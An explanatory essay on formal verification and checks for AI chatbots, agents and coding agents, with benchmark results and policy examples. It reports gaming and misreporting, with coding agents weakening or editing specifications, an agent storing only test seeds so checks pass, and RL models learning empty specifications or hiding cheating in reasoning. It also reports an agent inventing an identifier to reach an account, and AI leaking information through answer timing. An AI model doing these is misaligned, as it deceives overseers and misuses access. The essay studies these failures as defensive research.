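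They used 563 question-and-answer pairs based on ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. Of these, 377 were correct. The researchers made most of the others wrong deliberately, by removing a condition, reversing a claim or merging contradictory answers. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, with policy translations that nobody had corrected by hand. The service approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers and 10 of the 558 others. Three different percentages follow from these counts:

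- Only 10 of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, which gives 99.4% "soundness".
- Of the 179 approvals, 94.4% were right.
- The service approved 14.9% of the correct answers.

A checker that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues report the other figures too. They argue that companies mainly want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval, and that a rejected answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision. That priority is reasonable for a company, but the 94.4% figure is more useful to a customer who receives an approved answer, much as defendants and judges cared about different error rates in COMPAS. AWS's phrase about detecting correct responses is misleading, because the service failed to approve 85% of them.

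The same test included language models that judged each answer by reading the policy document, with no formal logic.

| Method | Wrong approvals | Correct answers approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 30 | 32.4% | 92.4% |
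| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 55.0% | 92.7% |

An approval from the formal check was barely more reliable than one from Claude alone, which approved nearly four times as many correct answers. Most of the formal check's lead in soundness therefore came from approving fewer answers. The formal check does have the advantage of identifying the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check them. The deliberately altered answers may differ from the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

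On 62 test cases about the airline's refunds, several hours of human corrections to the policy raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and eliminated both wrong approvals. These results probably overstate the benefit, since people had used some of the cases while making the corrections. In another experiment, on policies from six businesses, a language model revised rejected answers using the solver's feedback. The share judged valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds, but the same service supplied the feedback and judged the answers.

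There is little independent evidence. *The cure?* (2025) reports a small trial by the consultancy tecRacer in which the same questions gave different results on repeated runs. The likely cause is the translation into formulas, because the solver should give the same verdict for the same formulas.

### From answers to actions

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands such as one to cancel a particular order. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, most of them about specifying rules for agents, checking plans against those rules or enforcing the rules.

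Dantas and colleagues consider specification the main bottleneck. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language on one benchmark, 96.1% of its translations were well formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. For temporal logic, models wrote well-formed formulas more than 90% of the time, but correctness in meaning ranged from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Mathematicians have found the same kind of mistranslation in Lean. These figures come from older models, and the recent success with US tax forms suggests that current models would do much better. Dantas and colleagues give the planning-language result their lowest certainty rating, the same rating they give seven of their nine main claims.

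They find that runtime monitoring, which checks each action just before the agent takes it, is the only approach with demonstrated use in production. Their example is LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses to protect its agents. It scans for attempts to manipulate the agent, audits the agent's reasoning and analyses the code it writes, so much of it is ordinary detection rather than formal proof. Monitors also look only one or a few steps ahead, so, like the Pac-Man supervisor, they can allow a legal move that makes a later violation unavoidable. Checking a whole plan in advance avoids this but requires a fixed plan, and most agents decide what to do next as they go.

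### Blocked steps and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues attach great importance to an experiment in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with explicit rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. Two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, attempted 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. Each model attempted every task three times with no checker, three times with a general checker and three times with a checker that had the company's rules, for a total of 2,970 attempts. The checker was the same language model with different instructions, so the experiment didn't test formal verification.

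A blocked agent could revise its action up to three times. The table compares agents without a checker with agents whose checker had the rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
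| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that checkers intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, though elsewhere they describe this figure as a share of attempts. Safe completion did not exceed 5.3% in any configuration. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative. Adding a checker roughly doubled or tripled token use.

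Safe completion was already close to zero without a checker, and with one it stayed the same or rose slightly. The table therefore doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' claim that enforcement reduces safe completion, or their explanation that blocked agents found other unsafe routes. The most common violation was inventing an identifier. In one retail task, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. That agent had no checker, so blocking cannot have caused this violation. The experiment does show that stopping bad steps is not enough if the agent can't find good ones, but stronger models might find them much more often.

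Agent-C, a system in the survey, supports that interpretation. It translates rules about the order of actions into logic and constrains the model as it writes a tool call, so that the call follows the rules. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. For invented identifiers, Sah and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in earlier tool results. This check would not require interpreting what the customer or the agent meant.

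### Permissions written in a formal language

Amazon's Cedar is a language for access permissions, the rules about who may do what to which data. People can write a policy in it directly, without translating a handbook. A simplified policy for a refund agent might look like this:

`permit (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource) when { context.amount <= 100 && resource.customer == context.loggedInCustomer };`

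Suppose a company policy written in Cedar, a policy language, allows a refund if the amount is at most $100 and the order belongs to the logged-in customer. When the agent tries to refund $80, a separate program receives the amount, the order and the customer as data, checks both conditions, and allows or blocks the call. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides every "permit".

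This arrangement avoids most of the errors that affect Automated Reasoning checks. The Cedar text is the policy, so nobody has to translate it from an earlier document. The tool call is already structured, so no language model has to interpret it. The facts can come from the company's login system and order records, in which case an agent that invents a John Doe fails the second condition.

Cedar also does better because its task is easier. Whether an agent may refund a particular order can depend entirely on recorded data. A permission policy can't establish whether the parcel arrived broken, though whether the customer deserves a refund may depend on it. It also can't check whether a chatbot's explanation of the refund terms is correct.

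Many companies have already written their agents' instructions in English, so researchers are automating the translation into Cedar. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) rejects drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect, and a language model judges whether the remaining drafts match the instructions. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide policy writing. This translation can still introduce errors, but it happens before the agent starts work, so people can review the result once instead of relying on a new translation of every answer.

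Other projects use Lean for the checks. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies Lean-verified checks to proposed tool calls. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns a company's rules into a specification, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. People still have to check that the specification matches the rules.

Security specialists seem to consider permission frameworks for agents more important than formal verification of security properties. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked permission frameworks third in importance and formal verification ninth.

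Even a policy that people wrote formally can be incomplete. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses logical rules to control agents' tools, states that such rules are not "a proof that the policy is complete". The Cedar policy above caps each refund at $100 but would allow ten $100 refunds on the same order. To prevent this, someone has to anticipate the problem, record the running total of refunds for each order and add a condition that limits that total.

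## Coding agents: programs that meet the specification and miss the purpose

An AI agent that pays ten refunds of $100 on the same order obeys its permission policy but defeats its purpose. Coding agents are especially likely to find such gaps, because they try many versions of a program and keep whichever scores best. If a program scores well whenever a checker accepts its proof, the search favours anything that makes acceptance easier, whether or not the user wanted it. This is a Goodhart effect, which researchers can measure in software by testing what a specification allows.

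### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. A first specification might read:

For every input list, each item in the output is at least as large as the item before it.

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output, because an empty list has no items out of order. The specification should also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same items, each the same number of times. With both conditions, every list of numbers has exactly one acceptable output. For the input 3, 1, 3, that output is 1, 3, 3.

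If the user sorts customer orders by date instead, two orders from the same day can appear in either sequence. A user who has already sorted them by name and wants to keep that sequence within each day needs a third condition. Even then, the specification covers only which output goes with which input, not how long the program takes. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found the right one. A list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so this could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second. An ordinary sorting program needs fewer than 100 comparisons.

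Most specifications also have a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input. If an agent adds the precondition that the list has fewer than zero items, every program meets the specification, because no such list exists. The proof is valid but shows nothing about how the program handles real lists. An agent that can edit the specification could also delete the permutation condition. A company that counts how many of its functions have proofs may stop asking about running time, which the proofs don't cover.

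Weak specifications, impossible preconditions, edited specifications and neglected requirements can all let a program pass the checker without serving its purpose, but they have different remedies. An agent can also exploit a bug in the checker itself, which engineers can fix like any other.

### Weak specifications in verified code

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) examined 3,910 verified functions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input. By that definition, 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak. One function calculates how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would pass.

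The 85% overstates the problem, because some of this freedom is harmless. The specification for sorting orders by date is weak too, even if the user doesn't care how ties are ordered. But people are bad at spotting the harmful cases. In the hand-labeled benchmark, people got 20 of 218 labels wrong, and 19 of those 20 errors were weak specifications labeled strong.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) used a measure closer to what users want. It tested 14,936 specifications of Java functions, most of them written by language models and all accepted by a verifier, on correct outputs and on outputs altered to be wrong. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Another 22.7% had no postcondition, and in more than half of those cases the model had returned the program without any specification. Several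 of the models were old, including GPT-4o, so current agents probably do better.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. The researchers rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified Python by way of Dafny and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined requirement. The system's own worked example had no postcondition either, so the omissions don't show that the model was cutting corners. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% passed the benchmark's basic tests, but verification added very little to what those tests had already established.

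Human experts leave gaps as well. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still passed verification. Amaral and Mendes (2025) manually analysed part of their *MutDafny* results on 794 real Dafny programs and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines.

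### Preconditions that no input meets

A verifier treats a precondition as an assumption, so it does not reject one. The effect is clearest in Houdini, an older tool that Misu and colleagues included for comparison. Houdini fills in templates to produce many candidate conditions, then deletes those the verifier refutes. It never deletes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Houdini nonetheless had the highest acceptance rate in the comparison. On one benchmark, its acceptance rate was 94%, but only 2% of the functions got an adequate specification.

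Language models can produce empty proofs by accident. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked a model to formalize a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement no longer applied to anything and became provable.

Tests of outputs alone can miss this fault. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a specification that passed every test of its postcondition but accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. They built it to show that such a specification is possible, so it isn't evidence of how often models write one. The remedy is to test the precondition separately on inputs it should accept. Silva and colleagues also use Dafny to try to prove a false statement from the assumptions. If Dafny succeeds,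 the assumptions contradict each other, but they may still do so if it fails, because it doesn't find every proof.

### Agents that change what they have to prove

Misu and colleagues found that 5.6% of the verified specifications came with code the model had changed, usually inside the function it was supposed to describe. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports a similar problem, with models preserving the intended behaviour in 91% of the source code and 92% of the preconditions and postconditions. These figures don't show why the models made the changes. A model that misunderstands a function may rewrite it without trying to get around the verifier.

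Training can reinforce such accidents. In reinforcement learning on verifier feedback, an attempt at a meaningful specification often fails to verify and receives no reward, while the postcondition "true", which any output satisfies, verifies immediately. *SpecRL* (2026) warns that a model may therefore learn to write such empty specifications. To prevent this, its training method gives no reward for the postcondition "true", the precondition "false", or any attempt that changes the program. It also rewards specifications for rejecting wrong outputs.

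A list of forbidden tricks covers only the ones someone has thought of. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) adds an audit of the submitted code that can overrule the verifier. The audit excludes the model's written reasoning because earlier research found that penalising signs of cheating in the reasoning can teach models to hide them.

When a specification already exists, engineers can prevent the agent from changing it. *GenDB-V* (2026) does this for AI-written database code. Its specification files and the program's entry function are read-only. The entry function calls the agent's code and requires the result to meet the specification. The agent therefore can't weaken the specification, add assumptions about the input, or prove something about a function that the program never uses. This leaves the agent almost no way to edit the specification, but it also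 preserves any mistake already in it.

### The database that stopped storing data

In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The agents repeatedly redesigned each store for speed, and tests, rather than a proof, checked that it returned the right bytes. After about 12 rounds without progress, one store became roughly six times faster.

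A reviewer was surprised to find a random-number generator in the code that reads data. The benchmark had generated each test value from its key and a 16-byte seed. The agent exploited this by storing only the seed and recomputing each value when it was read. Every answer was correct, but the database no longer stored the values. In another run, the agent relied on the test keys being consecutive whole numbers, so the database would have silently returned wrong data for most real sets of keys.

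A proof would have exposed both tricks if the specification required the store to return the last value written, for every possible key and value. Liu and colleagues' sample specification uses 100-byte values, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, and a 16-byte seed can distinguish only 2¹²⁸ of them. Proofs have an advantage over tests here because an agent can't exploit regularities in the test data when the theorem covers all data.

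The same proof would not have prevented another failure. Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 GB, and the agent's first working store used all 8 GB while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds. The specification did not require leaving memory free for the rest of the work, though any engineer would have assumed it. Once the researchers added a field for spare capacity, the agent left about 15% free. They call the missing knowledge "engineering common sense" and argue that human specifications always leave some of it out. Their system now has a second agent that periodically inspects the code for such shortcuts and adds tests against them.

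### Requirements that no checker scores

An organization can neglect requirements even when no agent cheats. Lorica points out that a verified compression library could preserve data perfectly and still be slow or insecure. If managers reward teams for the share of code they verify, teams have a reason to put off work on speed and security and to choose tasks that are easy to specify.

The evidence for this is thinner than for weak specifications, and much of it comes from research practice. Vempaty and colleagues note that many evaluations report only the share of programs a verifier accepts, and Houdini would score very well on that measure. Misu and colleagues left out functions that return nothing, because their method had no result to test. That is reasonable in a study, but functions that save a file or send a payment often return nothing, so a company that verified only what was convenient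 might leave out some of its most important code.

Robodebt is a clearer case, because averaging annual totals let the Australian government avoid gathering evidence about individual fortnights.

Speed is one neglected requirement with a good partial remedy. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) observes that the need for a proof can push agents toward simple programs. Its method therefore uses a simple program as the specification, and an agent must write a faster one and prove that the two always give the same result. Benchmarks then measure the speed. Nobody has to write a separate specification, but the faster program inherits any bug in the simple one.

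### How well AI writes specifications

Early benchmarks mostly tested whether models could write proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a finished specification and had to write a program and a proof. The best single model solved 67.5% of the tasks in Dafny and 17.9% in Lean. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, since agents have proved theorems about a whole operating-system kernel.

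Two other benchmarks from 2025 test specification writing as a separate task. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 problems in Lean and tests each specification on outputs it should accept and outputs it should reject. CLEVER has 161 problems and compares the model's specification with a hidden reference version. Nair and colleagues found a misplaced condition in CLEVER's reference specification for the area of a triangle. It constrains the answer only when the base is 0, so it would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with base 2 and height 3. GPT-5.6 had written a specification that required the correct area, 3, and was right to differ from the reference.

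More recent scores are much higher, but they vary with the task. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write specifications for 581 competitive programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, other leading models 51% to 58%, and open models 21% to 26%. Newer models have appeared since that test in May. The agents often failed to specify problems they could already solve in code.

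Producing a specification, a program and a proof together is harder. On one part of the VeriContest benchmark, Vempaty and colleagues' system succeeded in 7.79% of attempts with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with a published 5.51% for GPT-5.5, though the two had different budgets. Many attempts failed because of the specification. Of 1,316 programs that had a proof and passed hidden tests of their behaviour, only 535 had a specification that passed its own tests.

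### Changing the program and testing the specification

Programmers can find a weak specification by deliberately damaging the program, a technique called mutation testing. If a sorting program is changed to lose its last item and the verifier still accepts it, the specification must be missing something. Silva and colleagues' tool makes many such changes automatically, keeps the altered programs that still verify, and searches for an input on which the altered and original programs disagree. For the ladder function, it replaced the whole calculation with 0. Given a single rung at height 463 and a longest permitted step of 1, the original program returned 462 and the altered one returned 0. Anyone can rerun both programs on this input to see evidence that the specification is weak. The tool found such evidence for 91.9% of the weak specifications.

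To show that a specification is strong, the tool calls the function twice on the same input and hides the function's code from the verifier. The verifier must prove from the specification alone that the two results are equal. For sorting numbers, the proof succeeds once the specification includes the permutation condition. But it would also succeed if the user wanted ascending order and both the program and the specification used descending order. Mutation compares a specification with a program, so it can't detect a mistake they share.

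Testing on examples can detect such a mistake if the examples come from a separate source. Agarwal and colleagues turn each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete cases. They illustrate the method with a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0.

| Test case | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 as input | Accept | The precondition forbids repeated numbers |
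| The list 3, 2, 3 as input | Reject | The precondition doesn't require a sorted list |
| In the first list, "not found" for 24 | Accept | The postcondition allows only successful searches |
| In the first list, position 3 for 20 | Reject | The postcondition allows any matching position |

The benchmark used official contest tests and "hacks", which are inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs. The hacks revealed faults that the official tests missed. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the benchmark's tests caught.

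Agents can also use such tests while they work. Misu and colleagues gave three agents either the verifier alone or the verifier plus scores from example tests, then judged the results on separate examples. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and VeriAct, an agent the researchers built, used GPT-6.1 Sol. A specification counts as "adequate" if it verifies and passes at least three-quarters of both kinds of output test.

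| Agent and benchmark | Adequate, verifier only | Adequate, with test scores | Verified, verifier only | Verified, with test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 60% | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 52% | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 57% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 25% | 41% | 74% | 69% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 23% | 28% | 68% | 45% |
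| VeriAct, FormalBench | 25% | 28% | 87% | 68% |

The share of adequate specifications rose in every row, although the gain was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and Claude Code on SpecGenBench. The share that verified fell in most rows, because stronger specifications are harder to prove and each agent had only ten tool calls. A team that tracked only the verification rate would have concluded that the feedback did harm. The adequacy measure matched the judgment of two human raters on only 67 of 100 specifications.

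Tests that the verifier should reject are useful too. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), ordinary tests caught most of the faulty specifications that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, but four programs still had faults in edge cases. When the researchers added tests that should fail, Claude corrected all four.

### Separate authors and the user's intent

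*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) supports De Millo and colleagues' demand that a specification and its program have separate origins. The study gave models a written requirement and a program that violated it. The models wrote a specification that fitted the requirement in only about a quarter of cases. When a specification wrongly let the program pass, the model had usually followed the faulty code rather than merely written too weak a specification.

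In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent translates eligibility rules into a specification and another translates them into a program. A proof that the two agree then counts as evidence that both agents read the rules the same way. But the second agent can write a program that calls the first agent's specification, so the two agree without a second interpretation of the rules. The researchers search for such calls and remove those cases from their results. They also use mutation to find specifications too weak for agreement to be much evidence of a shared reading.

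Even when separate agents write the specification and the program, both can misread the task in the same way. Vempaty and colleagues' system separates these roles and requires every proof to refer to the specification, yet 11% of its fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Faulty specifications may have caused these failures, but so may errors in the tests or in translating the programs into Rust.

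*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what a user wants into checkable statements, from single examples up to full logical specifications. For instance, a request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Expert review is not enough to establish that a specification is right. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. An empty list satisfied it, the same fault as in the first sorting specification, and automatic tests with altered outputs revealed the gap.

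A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. That is a large effect for a few yes-or-no questions, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Generating enough candidates for large programs also takes a lot of computation.

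TiCoder's questions also can't cover a behavior that none of its candidate programs shows. If every candidate sorts ties the same way, the user never learns that there was a choice. Questions about single outputs also don't reveal whether a program will be fast enough on a million items or whether a database will keep its data after a power cut, so someone still has to think of those requirements.

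## How much high-stakes work can be specified

Software is unusually easy to specify and test, and it makes up only part of the work people hand to AI. Whether people would gain from recasting some other task depends largely on five conditions:

- The output is a definite object, such as a schedule or a dose, that someone can hand to a checker.
- The requirement is shorter than the output and changes less often.
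- Instruments or records can supply the facts that the requirement mentions.
- The people affected accept the criterion.
- The harms that the criterion leaves out are tolerable, or something else guards against them.

Robodebt failed the condition about facts, because annual totals don't show fortnightly income. Bail scores meet it better but fail the condition about acceptance.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* sets limits that only partly overlap with these conditions. She wants the approach used where the science is well understood, chaotic dynamics don't dominate and there is no dependence on individual people's choices, and she excludes chatbots. Chaotic dynamics are a problem because small errors grow. If an error in today's weather map doubles every two days, it is about 1,000 times larger after 20 days. A sound model would then have to allow for almost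 any weather, so almost nothing about safety could be proved from it.

Individual choices are less of a problem when many independent ones average out. If each of a million households has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle at a given moment, the number of kettles in use will nearly always be within 1% of 100,000. That estimate fails when many people act at once, as at half-time in a televised football match, so a model of the grid has to allow for this.

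Ammann's limits concern whether a sound model of the world exists, so they are too strict for checks that don't need one. For example, a cap on refunds works even though each refund concerns a single customer, because the rule depends only on recorded amounts. Her limits also leave out disagreements about values, such as the one over bail scores.

### Eleven further tasks

The current plan for the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, lists 39 kinds of system that the programme would like people to be able to model formally. The first seven tasks in the table come from that list, and the last four are not on it. The final column is a rough judgement based on the five conditions.

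| Task | What a check could confirm | What it would leave out | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling | Two trains never have permission to enter the same stretch of track | Broken rails, people on the line | Good |
| Medical-device control | An insulin pump never exceeds a set hourly dose | Whether the doctor set the right dose | Good |
| Running a waterworks | Chlorine and pressure stay within limits | Contaminants that no sensor measures | Good |
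| Construction scheduling | No job starts before the jobs it depends on | Whether the estimated durations are right | Fair |
| Clinical-trial design | A useless drug has at most a 5% chance of appearing to work, under stated assumptions | Whether the trial measures what patients care about | Fair |
| Hospital triage | Staff see patients in the order that the written rules require | How ill each patient is, and whether the order is fair | Fair |
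| Epidemic forecasting | All parts of the model use the same assumptions | How people will change their behaviour | Poor |
| Clinical diagnosis | A proposed drug doesn't clash with recorded allergies or other drugs | What is wrong with the patient | Poor |
| Hiring | The employer applied the same recorded criteria to everyone | Who would do the job well | Poor |
| Military targeting | An authorised officer approved the strike, and the target is not on a no-strike list | Who is in the building, and whether the expected harm to civilians is justified | Poor |
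| Strategic advice | The figures in a plan add up | What rivals will do, and which goals are worth pursuing | Very poor |

Even tasks that are unlikely to be fully specified contain something that a program could usefully check. Checking for drug allergies can save lives without verifying the diagnosis. In military targeting, though, checking against a no-strike list misses the harm that matters most, because a strike on a hospital passes if nobody has put the hospital on the list.

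Employers see how well people work only after hiring them, so they lack the facts to check whether their hiring criteria turned away better candidates. For scientific models such as epidemic forecasts, the programme's plan suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. That aim is realistic but much weaker, since all the parts of a model can agree and still be wrong.

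Strategic advice has no single correct answer, and the adviser may be able to manipulate the person it advises. A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N, and letting them use the AI at most N times, for at most one bit each time. If N were 20, a minister could get 20 yes-or-no answers, enough to pick one option from a prepared list of about a million, but not enough to learn of an option missing from the list. The second commenter acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N, and that an AI might pass on extra information through the timing of its answers.

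### Utah's acne prescriptions

A task that is hard to specify can become easier to specify if people narrow what the AI may do. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

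A specification for the whole task would have to define correct diagnosis and suitable treatment. The narrowed task allows a much simpler rule:

For every prescription, the drug is on the list, and if the patient is among the first 100, a physician has approved it.

A program could enforce this rule without a theory of skin disease. The rule doesn't establish that the patient has acne, so someone with a different condition could receive a useless cream and see a doctor too late. But the list limits the harm from a wrong prescription. For example, it excludes isotretinoin pills, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. Patients who need the pills still have to see a doctor.

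Utah relies on legal liability as well as medical review to address the risks that the list doesn't remove. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and restricts the company to the services in its proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs.

Utah had already narrowed prescribing in another way, by limiting an AI to renewing prescriptions that patients already have. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the AI, from the company Doctronic, can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls these renewals "routine" and "guideline-based".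 Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

Reviews on this scale can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error for 3% of patients, physicians would have about a 5% chance of seeing no serious errors among the first 100. The chance would be about the same for an error rate of 0.6% over 500 patients, or 0.24% over 1,250. These figures assume that physicians notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones.

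Narrowing an AI's options to a short list of actions works when those actions are useful and fairly safe even if the AI has misjudged the situation. A list of mild creams comes close to this. Hiring has no such list, because choosing one candidate means rejecting another.

### A rough estimate of coverage

Usage data allow a rough estimate of how much AI use could have a worthwhile specification. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations in Claude's chat and Cowork products by their main output. Conversational outputs such as explanations make up about a third, written documents another third, and code and technical work about a sixth. These shares exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so they understate coding. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows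 AI skill builds over time* puts coding at 35% in February 2026.

Let c be the share of AI use that is code, s the share of that code with a worthwhile specification, and r the share of all other use with one. The total share of use with a worthwhile specification is then cs + (1 − c)r.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code as a share of use (c) | 17% | 30% | 35% |
| Code with a worthwhile specification (s) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
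| Other work with a worthwhile specification (r) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Coverage | 6% | 19% | 33% |

Only the first row comes from data. The values of s and r are guesses, which assume that some code is too short-lived to be worth specifying and that most documents and explanations have no useful specification. The data also cover only one company's products and count every conversation equally, whether it produces a recipe or a payment system. An estimate of about a fifth is plausible for Claude, but it could easily be off by a factor of two and may not hold for high-stakes work.

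Even where a specification is possible, people may not find it worth writing. The effort is easiest to justify for tasks that recur, but according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks made up only 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February, down from 24% in November. People also delegate the most judgment where a specification is hardest to write. In the June data, they give Claude the most freedom on work with many acceptable results, such as apps and presentations, and the least on easily specified work, such as calculations and translations.

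The share of AI use that formal checks cover can differ enormously from the share of risk they remove. To estimate the second, one would multiply each kind of task's share of total expected harm by the fraction of that harm a check prevents, then add the results. If attacks on faulty software account for 40% of the harm and proofs prevent half of that, proofs remove 20% of all harm, even if the software they cover makes up 1% of AI use. But if 90% of the harm comes from bad advice, manipulation and political decisions that checks can't cover, proofs can remove at most 10%, even if they cover a third of all use.

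Ammann's hopes are closer to the first calculation. She expects verified software and hardware to protect power, water and transport from both human attackers and rogue AI, and thinks that many narrow applications could together cover quite a lot. One commenter replied that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". Another thought security and safety were inseparable, because a state that can break into an AI company can steal its models and use them. That is a good reason to count security as part of AI safety, but it doesn't show how much of AI safety it makes up.

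### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some skeptics argue on mathematical grounds that formal checking must fail whatever the task. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves the theorem and applies it to AI.

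The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this version of the argument:

1. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether a program will ever perform some forbidden action, such as deleting a protected file.
2. Take any program M and input w. Write a new program that simulates M on w without touching any files, and deletes the protected file if the simulation stops.
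3. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w.
4. The verifier would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

This argument assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, that the property concerns what the programs do, and that the verifier must answer correctly for every program. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make verification possible. A rule about a program's text, such as a ban on any delete command, is easy to check. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a verifier could examine every state, but even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one.

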